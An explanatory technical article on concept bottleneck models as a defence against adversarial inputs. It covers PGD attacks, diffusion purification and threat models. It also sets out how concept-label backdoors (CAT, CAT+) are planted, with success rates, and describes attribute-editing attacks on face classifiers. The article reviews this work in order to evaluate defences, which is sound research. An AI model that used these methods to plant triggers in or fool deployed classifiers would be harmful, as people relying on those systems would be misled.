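# Concept bottlenecks as a defence against adversarial inputs

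## How a concept bottleneck works and why it might stop an attack

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer in two stages. The first stage turns an input, such as a photograph of a bird, into scores for a list of named properties, called concepts, such as "has a red wing" or "has a curved beak". The second stage picks the label, here the species, from the concept scores alone. Models of this kind existed by 2009, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and usual form. They wanted a radiologist or a birdwatcher to be able to read the concept scores, correct a wrong one and see how the label changes, and did not propose the design as a security measure.

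The idea of using a bottleneck as a defence came from a known weakness of image classifiers. An attacker can change a classifier's answer by altering a picture too slightly for anyone to notice. Such an alteration does not turn a red wing blue, so a model that bases its answer on whether the wing is red might give the same answer before and after. Whether that happens in practice is unsettled. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, found that earlier studies conflict on whether a bottleneck makes a classifier harder to fool, and most of the direct evidence comes from small image datasets.

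### How an attack on an image works

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model err. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They shifted each value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, which on their network's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the network labelled the panda a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the result.

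They use simple arithmetic to explain why such small changes are enough. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Changing every value by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases it by ε × m × n. The increase grows with the number of values, even though no single value changes by more than ε. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the size Koh and colleagues used for their bird models, has 268,203 values. With an average weight of 0.001 and a change of 0.03 per value, the sum rises by about 8. If the sum is the log-odds of one label against another, the odds increase about three-thousandfold.

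A defence therefore needs a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. The ℓ0 norm counts how many numbers changed, which suits attacks on a list of yes-or-no concepts. The usual budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, as in *PurSAMERE* (2026). This allows each number to change by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

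A network's measured robustness depends on the norm used to limit the attack. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, list an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 96.36% accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) and 0.00% accuracy under attack (robust accuracy) in ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2. One defended network in their comparison had 70.72% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attack but 8.48% under ℓ1.

Most of the experiments on concept bottlenecks use projected gradient descent (PGD) or a relative of it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. The attacker starts at the original image, or at a random point near it, and repeats one update:

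xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here L is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the true label y. The gradient ∇ₓL shows how the loss would respond to a small increase in each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge.

Suppose three pixels have values of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90, and the attack uses a step size of 0.01 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. If the gradient is 1.7, −0.02 and 0.3, its signs are +, − and +, so one step gives 0.51, 0.19 and 0.91. The middle value moves as far as the others although its gradient is tiny. If the signs stay the same, three steps give 0.53, 0.17 and 0.93. A fourth step would give 0.54, 0.16 and 0.94, which would exceed the budget, so the projection returns the values to 0.53, 0.17 and 0.93. In a real attack the signs do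 change, because the attacker recomputes the gradient at each step.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also used PGD in a defence, adversarial training, which remains the baseline that new defences have to beat. It runs PGD on the training images and trains the network to label the results correctly. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

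### Two stages and three ways to train them

A CBM computes label = h(g(x)), where the concept predictor g maps the input x to k concept scores and the label head h maps those scores to a label. (The h follows Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*; Koh and colleagues write f.) The label head receives only these k scores. Koh and colleagues discuss adding a direct connection from input to label for cases where the concept list is incomplete. That connection would bypass the defence, because pixel detail could then reach the label without passing through any concept.

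Building one is easy if the annotations exist. The designer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to k units, and adds a loss L_C that penalises each unit for departing from its concept's true value c. The usual loss L_Y penalises wrong labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two, with each sum running over the training examples:

| Training | Concept predictor g minimises | Label head h minimises |
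|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(h(c), y) |
| Sequential | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(h(g(x)), y), with g fixed |
| Joint | Σ [L_Y(h(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)], together with h | the same sum, together with g |

With independent training, the label head learns from true concept values but in use receives g's imperfect predictions. Sequential training removes that mismatch by training the label head on g's actual output, mistakes included. Only joint training lets the label loss alter the concept scores, to an extent set by the weight λ. As λ approaches zero, the concepts stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary network, while a very large λ amounts to sequential training.

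On the bird task, Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01. The joint model got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 24.3% for the sequential model and 24.0% for the independent one, so a designer who looks only at accuracy will choose joint training. But joint training may cause leakage, where the score for "red wing" also carries information about the picture other than how red the wing is.

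A concept predictor normally produces a score between 0 and 1. The designer can pass that score on unchanged (a soft concept) or round it to yes or no (a hard concept), a distinction Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) set out in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. With hard concepts, an attack has no effect on the label until it pushes some score across the threshold, whereas soft concepts pass every small shift on to the label head. The sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues are softer still, since they pass on the raw numbers without first converting them to the range 0 to 1. Adding that conversion back to the joint model raised its error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

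### The bird photographs

Most of the experiments use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph is labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes for things like wing colour and beak shape. The labels are noisy because each came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and where one worker ticked a red belly, another might tick "rufous", a reddish brown.

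Koh and colleagues cleaned this up in two steps that many later studies copied. First they took a majority vote within each species, so that if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labelled as having them. Then they dropped every attribute present in fewer than ten species after the vote, which left 112 concepts.

Because of the vote, all training images of a species share one list of concept values, whatever a particular photograph shows. A bird whose belly is hidden is still labelled red-bellied if its species is, and males and females get the same plumage labels. Training therefore rewards a concept predictor for guessing some concepts from the rest of the bird, so high concept accuracy on CUB does not necessarily mean that the model detects each property where a person would look for it.

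Experiments described as "on CUB" also use rather different setups. Zhang and colleagues keep 15 concepts by default, while Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, keeps all 312 attributes but only 15 species.

### Purifiers, an older relative

The idea of getting rid of the attack before the model decides is older than its use with concepts. A purifier P sits in front of an existing classifier C, which then labels P(x) instead of x. The best-known kind uses a diffusion model, the type of image generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise bit by bit. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the method under the name DiffPure. It first drowns the suspect image in noise:

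x_noisy = √a · x_adv + √(1 − a) · z

where z is random Gaussian noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. Then the diffusion model removes the noise and hands a clean-looking picture to the classifier. At a = 0.9, an attacker's change of 0.03 shrinks to about 0.028 and lies under noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, some eleven times larger. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as the noise increases.

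The noise degrades the whole picture, so there must be enough to remove the attack but not so much that it destroys the bird. According to *LightPure* (2024), 7.5% to 15% of the full noising process is enough, depending on the dataset. In *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025), Fu, Wu and colleagues choose the amount separately for each image. They add noise until adding more barely changes the model's internal representation of the picture, then denoise it.

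Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was up to 5.44 percentage points above that of adversarial training. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later tests found the early gains were overestimated. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, DiffPure keeps 42.20% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, while the adversarially trained networks keep between 64% and 71%. A PGD attacker needs the gradient through the whole noising and denoising sequence, which is random and takes a lot of memory to compute. Attacks that use an approximate gradient make the defence look better than it is. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) provides a way to compute the exact gradient within ordinary memory limits.

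Like a purifier, a concept bottleneck discards information before the decision. A purifier outputs a full image, which can still carry many kinds of detail and which an existing classifier can take as input. A concept predictor outputs only a short list of concepts, so it needs a label head trained to predict the label from them.

### The case for the defence

The argument that a concept bottleneck should stop attacks needs three premises, and it fails if any of them does:

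1. Attacks work through detail in the input that no concept names.
2. The concept layer drops that detail.
3. The concept scores are themselves hard to move.

The claim about unnamed detail goes back to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). They call a pattern in the data useful if it correlates with the right label, and non-robust if an attacker within the budget can destroy or reverse that correlation. A classifier trained only for accuracy will learn any useful pattern, robust or not.

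To show that non-robust patterns are real, researchers slightly altered training images so that a standard network misclassified each one, then relabelled the images with the classes the network had chosen. To a person, every altered image looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. Only the small alterations connected the images to their new labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that really do predict the class.

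*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes robust patterns as showing recognisable edges and colours, while these patterns look like noise to people, so nobody would write a concept for them. Ilyas and colleagues allow that some attacks may work in other ways, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular trained network instead of patterns in the data.

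The simplest support for the claim that the concept layer drops such detail is how few values it passes on. A bird photograph enters as 268,203 numbers and leaves as 112 concepts, which carry at most 112 bits if the concepts are hard. Rasheed and colleagues make the argument with gradients, measuring a model's vulnerability by how strongly its output responds to small changes in the input. In a CBM, that response is the product of how strongly the concepts respond to the input and how strongly the label responds to the concepts. They argue that this product should be smaller than the response of an ordinary network if g has learned to ignore variation irrelevant to the concepts.

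Koh and colleagues had already found a similar effect without an attacker. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary model misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint CBM misclassified 48.2%. They suggested that because many species share a concept, the concept predictor is trained on "black wing" against many backgrounds and is less likely to rely on any of them. They added that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

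The last premise is needed because the concept predictor is also a neural network, and *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) presents attacks that directly target its scores. An attacker who can make the predictor score "red wing" as absent does not need to get anything else past the bottleneck.

Sridhar states the premise mathematically. Suppose that moving the input by some ℓ2 distance never moves the concept scores by more than L times that distance. Then shifting the scores by an amount s takes an input change of at least s / L. The smaller L is, the more the attacker has to alter the picture.

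An attacker who may change each of the image's 268,203 numbers by up to 8/255 can move the image an ℓ2 distance of about 16. L would have to be below about 0.03 for this inequality alone to guarantee that no such attack shifts a concept score by 0.5, for example from a confident yes to a doubtful no.

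## Deciding which changes to the input the defence must withstand

A defence that withstands one kind of change can fail against another, so a designer has to decide what the attacker can alter and by how much. With a concept bottleneck, an attacker can change the pixels, visible properties of the subject, the concept scores inside the model, or the concept labels the model learns from. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a face as a man or a woman, using concepts such as "moustache", "long hair" and "eyeglasses". The attacker wants it to label a photograph of a woman as "man".

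| Threat | What the attacker does | How to measure the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | Adds faint noise to the photograph | Size of the change to the pixel values, in a stated norm |
| Attribute-level changes | Gives the woman eyeglasses or a moustache | Number of attributes changed, or whether the picture still shows the same woman |
| Direct changes to concept scores | Raises the "moustache" score inside the model | ℓ2 size of the change, or number of concepts changed |
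| Tampering with concept labels | Records false concepts for some training photographs | Share of photographs altered, and number of concepts altered in each |

The usual argument for a bottleneck is that faint noise does not change any concept, which covers only small pixel changes. An attacker could instead actually change the attributes of the woman in the image. One who can write to the concept scores or the training data does not need to fool the concept predictor at all.

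### Direct changes to the concept scores

An attacker can change the concept scores directly, because CBMs are designed to let people edit them. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a user who corrects up to b wrongly predicted concepts before the label head receives them. Anyone with access to that interface can also enter false values, so an attacker could change up to b concepts too. Honest users also enter false values by accident. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) deliberately entered wrong values and found that models trained on clean concept labels lost little accuracy when only a few values were wrong.

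For soft concepts the ℓ2 norm is a finer measure. Sridhar derives the smallest change that flips the label when the label head is linear, meaning that it gives each label a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant:

smallest ℓ2 change = m / ‖w_t − w_y‖₂

Here m is the score of the correct label y minus the score of the attacker's label t, and w_y and w_t are the two labels' weights on the concepts. The smallest successful attack moves each concept in proportion to its weight for t minus its weight for y.

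Suppose the face classifier computes 1.45 + 3 × moustache − 4 × long hair, gives eyeglasses no weight, and labels the face "man" if the result is above zero. A woman with scores of 0.05 for moustache and 0.90 for long hair gets −2. The weights (3, −4, 0) have length 5, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary has length 2/5 = 0.4. It raises the moustache score to 0.29 and lowers the long-hair score to 0.58. If the model then rounds the scores, the attack fails, because 0.29 still rounds to 0 and 0.58 still rounds to 1. But an attacker who can change the rounded scores directly needs to flip only one concept. Setting "long hair" to 0 gives a result of 1.45 and the label "man".

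In Sridhar's undefended model for 15 bird species, the average change needed was 0.46. The model has 312 scores between 0 and 1, so the largest possible change is √312, about 17.7, and a change of 0.46 spread evenly would move each score by only 0.026. This figure applies to an attacker who can edit the scores directly. An attacker with access only to the photograph has to find pixel changes that produce the shift in the scores, as in the erasure and introduction attacks of Sinha and colleagues, which remove or add concepts. *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) defines these attacks as leaving the label unchanged.

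### Tampering with concept labels during training

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. The model works normally until a chosen trigger appears. To plant one in the face classifier, an attacker could take some photographs of women, label each woman as wearing a hat, earrings and a necktie regardless of what she is wearing, and relabel her as a man. The model would then learn to predict "man" from this combination.

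Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced this attack on CBMs, called CAT, in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*. Their attacker can read all the training data but may alter only a fixed share of the examples, the injection rate. The trigger size is the number of concepts the attacker overwrites in each of those examples. CAT selects concepts only weakly related to the target label, because people are less likely to notice changes there, and sets them all to whichever value is rarer in the dataset. A stronger version, CAT+, builds the trigger one concept at a time, each time choosing the concept and value most strongly associated with the target label.

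On CUB, Lai and colleagues used a trigger of 20 concepts out of 116. The model's accuracy before any tampering was 80.70%.

| Injection rate | Accuracy without the trigger, CAT+ | Attack success, CAT | Attack success, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80.26% | 24.36% | 77.65% |
| 5% | 78.82% | 35.90% | 87.51% |
| 10% | 75.53% | 59.28% | 93.01% |

At a 5% injection rate, CAT succeeded 35.90% of the time and CAT+ 87.51%, while ordinary accuracy fell by about two points. On a second dataset, of animals, CAT+ had no clear advantage, and both succeeded about 65% of the time at the highest injection rate.

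These figures overstate the danger from someone who can only tamper with training data. In their test, Lai and colleagues wrote the trigger directly into the predicted concept scores. An attacker who cannot edit those scores would need a photograph in which the concept predictor finds all 20 trigger concepts, and Lai and colleagues offer only preliminary work on how to make one. The success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can both corrupt the training data and edit the scores once the model is in use.

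The tampering would also be easy to notice in a dataset like CUB. Its 200 species have roughly equal numbers of photographs, so relabelling 5% of all photographs as one species would add about ten times as many as that species originally had. Lai and colleagues tested detection by asking three computer-vision experts to pick out 30 poisoned examples from a set of 60 by their concepts. The experts' F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned examples they found with the share of their picks that were correct, were 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061. Calling all 60 examples poisoned would have scored 0.667. By contrast, *Birds look like cars* (2025) argues that named concepts could make backdoors much easier to discover because a person can compare them with the picture. For example, a necktie recorded among the concepts but not visible in the photograph would be a warning sign.

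A drop in accuracy is a poor warning sign of a backdoor, because one alters so few concept labels. Overwriting 20 of 116 concepts in 5% of the examples changes less than 1% of all concept labels. Careless annotation lowers accuracy far more. When Park and colleagues flipped each concept label in CUB at random with a probability of 20%, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 50.4%, and at 40% it fell to 4.0%.

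The team that built CAT also proposed a defence, ConceptGuard, in *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024). They sort the concepts into groups by the similarity of their names, train a separate classifier on each group and let the classifiers vote. With four groups on CUB, the success rate of CAT+ fell from 89.68% to 17.16%. They also prove that a trigger cannot change the vote if it has no more concepts than half the winning label's lead. But four classifiers can give a lead of at most four votes, so the proof covers triggers of at most two concepts, and the tested trigger had 20. The measured improvement also depends on the grouping. On the animal dataset, CAT+ was slightly more successful against five groups than against no defence.

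In a later variant, described in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025), the attacker adds a concept layer to a model that describes pictures in words, and manipulates the concepts linked to "cat" during training. The finished model no longer uses the layer but still misnames cats, even though the attacker's training data contained no pictures of cats.

### How attackers change visible attributes

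An attribute-level attack makes a visible change that looks natural. The attacker needs to edit one property of a face while leaving the rest alone, and image generators can do this. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) used one called a Fader Network. Its encoder compresses the photograph into a code that carries as little information as possible about a property such as eyeglasses. Its decoder rebuilds the face from that code and a separate number that controls the eyeglasses.

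The attacker feeds the rebuilt face to the target classifier and computes how a small change in the eyeglasses number would affect the classifier's loss. The attacker then adjusts the number, rebuilds the face and repeats the process until the predicted label changes. This resembles PGD, except that the attacker adjusts a few attribute values instead of every pixel.

Joshi and colleagues attacked a classifier that told men from women with 99.7% accuracy. On 500 test photographs they compared their attack with simply trying ten random settings and keeping the worst:

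| Attributes the attacker may change | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Age, chubbiness and pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache and hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

With one attribute, the attacker has a single number to set, and ten random tries should cover its normal range fairly well. Those tries did so little harm that the successful settings were probably rare or extreme, and ordinary eyeglasses probably seldom fooled the classifier. But in the two runs that included a moustache, random settings did about as much harm as the attack, or more. A moustache is strong evidence for the label "man", so adding one may be enough to fool the classifier without carefully tuning the settings. These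 runs also used a different generator, AttGAN, which may explain part of the difference.

A pixel norm is of little use as a budget here, because the multi-attribute attacks changed pixel values by as much as 1.74. If the values ran from −1 to 1, as is common for such generators, that is about 28 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Joshi and colleagues instead relate the attacker's power to the number of attributes, and for a simple linear classifier they prove an error bound that grows with that number.

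Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, attacked face verification, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. Their attacker edits a photograph of one person until the system accepts it as somebody else. They used a generator to change one of 17 attributes, such as hair colour, and then blended the original and edited versions. The simpler way to blend uses a single number that sets how blonde the hair is. The other way blends the generator's feature maps, the grids of internal numbers from which it draws the picture:

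f* = β ⊙ f_original + (1 − β) ⊙ f_edited

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and β holds a separate value between 0 and 1 for each entry. The attacker can therefore mix the two versions differently at every point, but a penalty keeps the mixture smooth.

With the system set to accept one stranger in 1,000, blending the attribute values succeeded for one face in 1,280, while blending the feature maps succeeded for every face. Blonde hair by itself rarely fooled the system. The feature-map attack succeeded because it gave fine control over how the generator drew the hair.

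The pictures also worked on systems that Qiu and colleagues had not used to make them. Face++, a commercial service, accepted 67.69% of them, compared with 56.12% for the best pixel attack. Adversarial training did not help much. A network trained that way was 46.7% accurate against PGD but 10% accurate against SemanticAdv. The closest they came to testing a concept-based defence was a detector that relies on a network's internal attribute features. It caught 8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary photographs, so it was no better than chance.

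Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, do not start from a particular photograph at all. By "concept" they mean the identity of a thing, such as one long-eared corgi, and not a named attribute. Applied to the face classifier, their attack would generate new photographs of the same woman in other poses and places until one of them received the label "man". It draws pictures x with a probability proportional to a product:

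p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x)

The factor p_vic is large where the classifier favours the attacker's target label, and p_dis is large where the picture looks like the corgi. p_dis replaces a perturbation budget. It comes from a diffusion model trained on five or six photographs of the corgi and 30 generated ones. A bell curve around one photograph would instead penalise ℓ2 distance from that photograph. Pictures of the corgi in many settings overlap more with the pictures the classifier assigns to the target label than pictures close to a single photograph do.

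Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues tested their attack on 26 animals and objects with 30 target labels each, keeping the best of ten samples every time. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, gave the target label in 97.82% of cases, compared with 59.23% for a version of the attack built around a single photograph. In a user study, the attack's images scored 0.97 for similarity to the original, against 0.80 for the single-photograph version. But the attack depends heavily on access to the classifier. On eight other networks, the target label was among the top five answers at most 11.54% of the time.

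### When a bottleneck can help

All three groups attacked ordinary networks, so we can only infer how a bottleneck would respond to these attacks. Its response depends on whether its vocabulary (the list of concepts) includes the changed attribute, and whether that attribute is relevant to the label.

Suppose the attacker changes the wall behind the woman and no concept describes backgrounds. An ideal concept predictor returns the same scores, so the label cannot change. The SemanticAdv result is encouraging because most of that attack's effect came from detail that no one would name, and a concept layer that reported only "blonde hair" would discard that detail. But a real concept predictor may still respond to it, and an attacker who knows about the bottleneck can shape the detail to alter the concept scores.

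Eyeglasses are in the vocabulary but should not affect the label. If an attacker adds them, a correct concept predictor will detect them, so the defence depends on the label head giving them no weight. But a label head trained for accuracy will learn to use eyeglasses if they help predict the label, as they do when the men in the training photographs wear glasses more often than the women. In experiments on generated images, Zhang, Hu and colleagues found CBMs fairly insensitive to changes in irrelevant concepts, but a backdoor such as CAT can undo this by deliberately making such concepts affect the label. The designer can delete "eyeglasses" from the vocabulary, so that an ideal concept predictor ignores them.

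"Moustache" is in the vocabulary and affects the label. If the woman puts on a false one, a correct concept predictor detects a moustache. With the weights in the earlier example, a score of 1 for moustache gives 1.45 + 3 − 3.6 = 0.85, so the label flips to "man". Because the concept predictor's output is correct, making it more accurate would only make the attack succeed more reliably.

Whether the classifier's answer is now wrong depends on what the label describes. If it describes the person, she is still a woman and the attack has succeeded. If it describes how the person in the picture looks, people asked to label the edited photograph might also say "man", and the classifier's answer would be correct. Joshi and colleagues scored their edited faces against the original labels, so some of the errors they measured may be correct answers in this second sense, especially where the attacker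 could change a moustache, hair colour and eyebrows together. Qiu and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing attributes that should not change a person's identity, and Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues did so by asking people to compare the pictures.

A real edit can do several of these things at once, such as adding a moustache along with detail that distorts the "long hair" score. To separate the effects, a designer can have people record the concepts visible in the edited photograph and give those values to the label head. If the label becomes correct, the error came from the concept predictor, and a more robust one would help. If the label stays wrong, the designer has to remove "moustache" from the vocabulary or add concepts that are harder to fake, such as jaw shape.

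## Choosing the concepts and counting the accuracy they cost

Deleting "moustache" from the face classifier's vocabulary stops an attacker from fooling it with a false moustache, but also removes evidence that helped it classify ordinary photographs. Similarly, if the whole concept list captures very little of the picture, an attacker has little to change, but the model gets more unaltered pictures wrong. How much accuracy it loses depends on which concepts the designer picks, where they come from, and whether the label head receives any other input.

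### Why a concept list costs accuracy

The concept predictor computes its scores from the picture, so the scores cannot carry more information about the label than the picture does. In the notation of information theory:

I(Y; Ĉ) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here Y is the label, X is the picture, Ĉ is the set of concept scores, and I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. The two sides are equal only if the scores retain all the information the picture contains about the label.

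If the concept list leaves out something important, it limits the accuracy the model can reach. Suppose ten classes of bird are equally common and two of them, crows and ravens, have identical concept values. The label head can get the other eight classes right, which make up 80% of the pictures. It receives the same input for every crow and raven, so it has to give them all the same label, which is right for at most one of the two classes. That adds at most 10%, so accuracy can't exceed 90%, even with a perfect concept predictor.

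For correct, hard concepts the general formula is:

highest possible accuracy = Σ_c max_y P(y, c)

With hard concepts, the most accurate label head picks the label y that most often goes with each list of concept values c. Soft concepts can allow higher accuracy. The concept predictor might score "black wing" at 0.93 for crows and 0.97 for ravens, and the label head can learn to tell the birds apart from that difference. Their wings are equally black, so the extra accuracy comes from leakage.

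A long list of concepts is not necessarily a good one. Eight yes-or-no concepts have 256 combinations, enough to distinguish the 200 species in CUB, but only if each species has a different combination. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls a list complete when I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that someone who knew the true concept values C would learn almost nothing more about the label Y from the image X. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that complete lists are rare in practice because annotation is expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need.

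Even with a complete list of concepts, a CBM can lose accuracy if its concept predictor makes mistakes. On real photographs, it is hard to separate these mistakes from the effect of missing concepts, because nobody knows the true rule linking concepts to labels. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using computer-drawn robots, which a known rule sorts into two invented types according to body parts such as feet and knees. An ordinary network labelled about 88% of the robots correctly. A CBM given exactly the seven concepts in the rule scored 84.5%, and 92.0% once the researchers had corrected all its concept scores. Its shortfall therefore came from errors in detecting the concepts, such as knees, which it detected no better than chance.

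In a second version, the concepts were those that annotators would list after seeing a sample of robots. The sample contained only six of the ten foot shapes, and each of the six had its own concept. Accuracy fell to 77.6%. In the test, 40% of the robots had feet of an unseen shape, so every foot concept was false for them. Even with all concepts corrected, the model labelled only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. With the broader concept "pointy feet", which the true rule uses, it correctly labelled 91% of the robots with unseen foot shapes. A designer who expects new kinds of input therefore does better with a broad concept than with a separate concept for each case seen so far.

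Training on an incomplete list can also damage the rest of the model. One design in the same benchmark uses a single internal encoding of the picture both to detect concepts and to predict the label. Its accuracy rose by 8 points when the researchers removed the concept terms from its training loss.

A bottleneck can also increase accuracy if the label is a simple rule applied to the concepts. The benchmark's other task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, and the 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. The models could abstain but had to be right on 99% of the boards they answered. The CBM answered 79.8% of the boards and the ordinary network 2.6%, probably because the ordinary network had to learn the whole rule at once. But the rule is sensitive to errors in the concepts. When the researchers shrank the images, each concept predictor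 became only a few percentage points less accurate, yet the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. An attacker who wants a valid board rejected needs to flip only one concept.

### Where the concepts come from

The original design uses hand-labelled concepts, so a task with 112 concepts needs 112 annotations for every training picture. Few datasets have these annotations. *Measuring What Matters* surveyed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks published since 2020 and found that 72 used the CUB dataset. Hand-labelled concepts help a defender because a person can compare the concept scores with the picture.

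Post-hoc concepts are added to an existing network without retraining it. The designer works with the network's feature vector, the list of numbers it computes just before its output. For each concept, the designer collects pictures with and without it and finds the direction in which their feature vectors differ. A new picture's concept score is how far its feature vector lies along that direction. The designer then trains a small label head to predict the label from these scores. The original network keeps any weaknesses it had, so an attack that moves its feature vector can also move the concept scores. Zhang and colleagues compared a post-hoc bottleneck with an ordinary classifier built on the same network and found no general gain in robustness.

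Many newer methods start from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. One network turns a picture into a vector and the other does the same for text, so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The designer can therefore write a concept as a phrase, such as "a bird with a curved beak", and use the similarity between the phrase's vector and the picture's vector as the concept score, without anyone having to annotate pictures.

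A language model can propose the phrases, so nobody has to write them either. But Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) point out in *Concepts from Representations* that such lists often include things no picture can show, like the taste of a food or the behaviour of a bird. CLIP will still return a score for "tastes sweet", but that score must come from some other property of the picture. Nobody knows which property, so a person cannot check the concept even though its name is readable.

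Another approach takes the concepts from the network itself. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite a feature vector as a combination of a few features out of thousands. The designer then names each feature, for example by finding the word whose CLIP vector is closest to it. Gong and colleagues find candidate concepts with an SAE, describe and filter them with language models, and then express each picture's vector as a weighted sum of a few concept directions.

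Their comparison uses the same version of CLIP for all of these. The unrestricted model is a linear classifier that uses the whole feature vector.

| Concept layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unrestricted) | 88.80% | 70.10% | 72.14% |
| Hand-labelled (original CBM) | not given | not given | 65.13% |
| Post-hoc directions (PCBM) | 84.50% | 56.00% | 63.63% |
| Proposed by a language model (label-free CBM) | 86.40% | 65.13% | 62.40% |
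| SAE features, named afterwards (DN-CBM) | 87.60% | 67.50% | 68.38% |
| Sparse sum of concept directions (PCBM-ReD) | 88.61% | 70.03% | 72.01% |

Post-hoc directions lose about four points on CIFAR-10 but 14 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. With more classes, some are more likely to be hard to tell apart by the listed concepts. The sparse sum, Gong and colleagues' own method, loses at most 0.2 points on any of the three datasets. With a larger CLIP model, it averaged 86.97% over eleven datasets, compared with 87.38% for the unrestricted classifier and 85.72% for LaBo, another method that takes its concepts from a language model.

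The table also leaves out CompDL, which uses concepts written by people but scores them with CLIP. It reached 54.19% accuracy on CUB, eleven points below the CBM trained on hand-made annotations. A sensible list of concepts is therefore not enough if the scores are poor.

### Concept embeddings

A concept embedding gives the label head more room by passing on a vector for each concept instead of a single score. The concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from the picture for every concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability p that the concept is present:

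v = p · v_present + (1 − p) · v_absent

Both vectors depend on the picture and have many entries, so they can carry details that have nothing to do with the concept. *Measuring What Matters* compares the CEM with a plain CBM on the robots, using five lists of concepts:

| Concepts | Plain CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 84.2% |
| Those annotators would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.8% |
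| The same list, with CLIP deciding which robots have them | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 85.3% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 83.8% |

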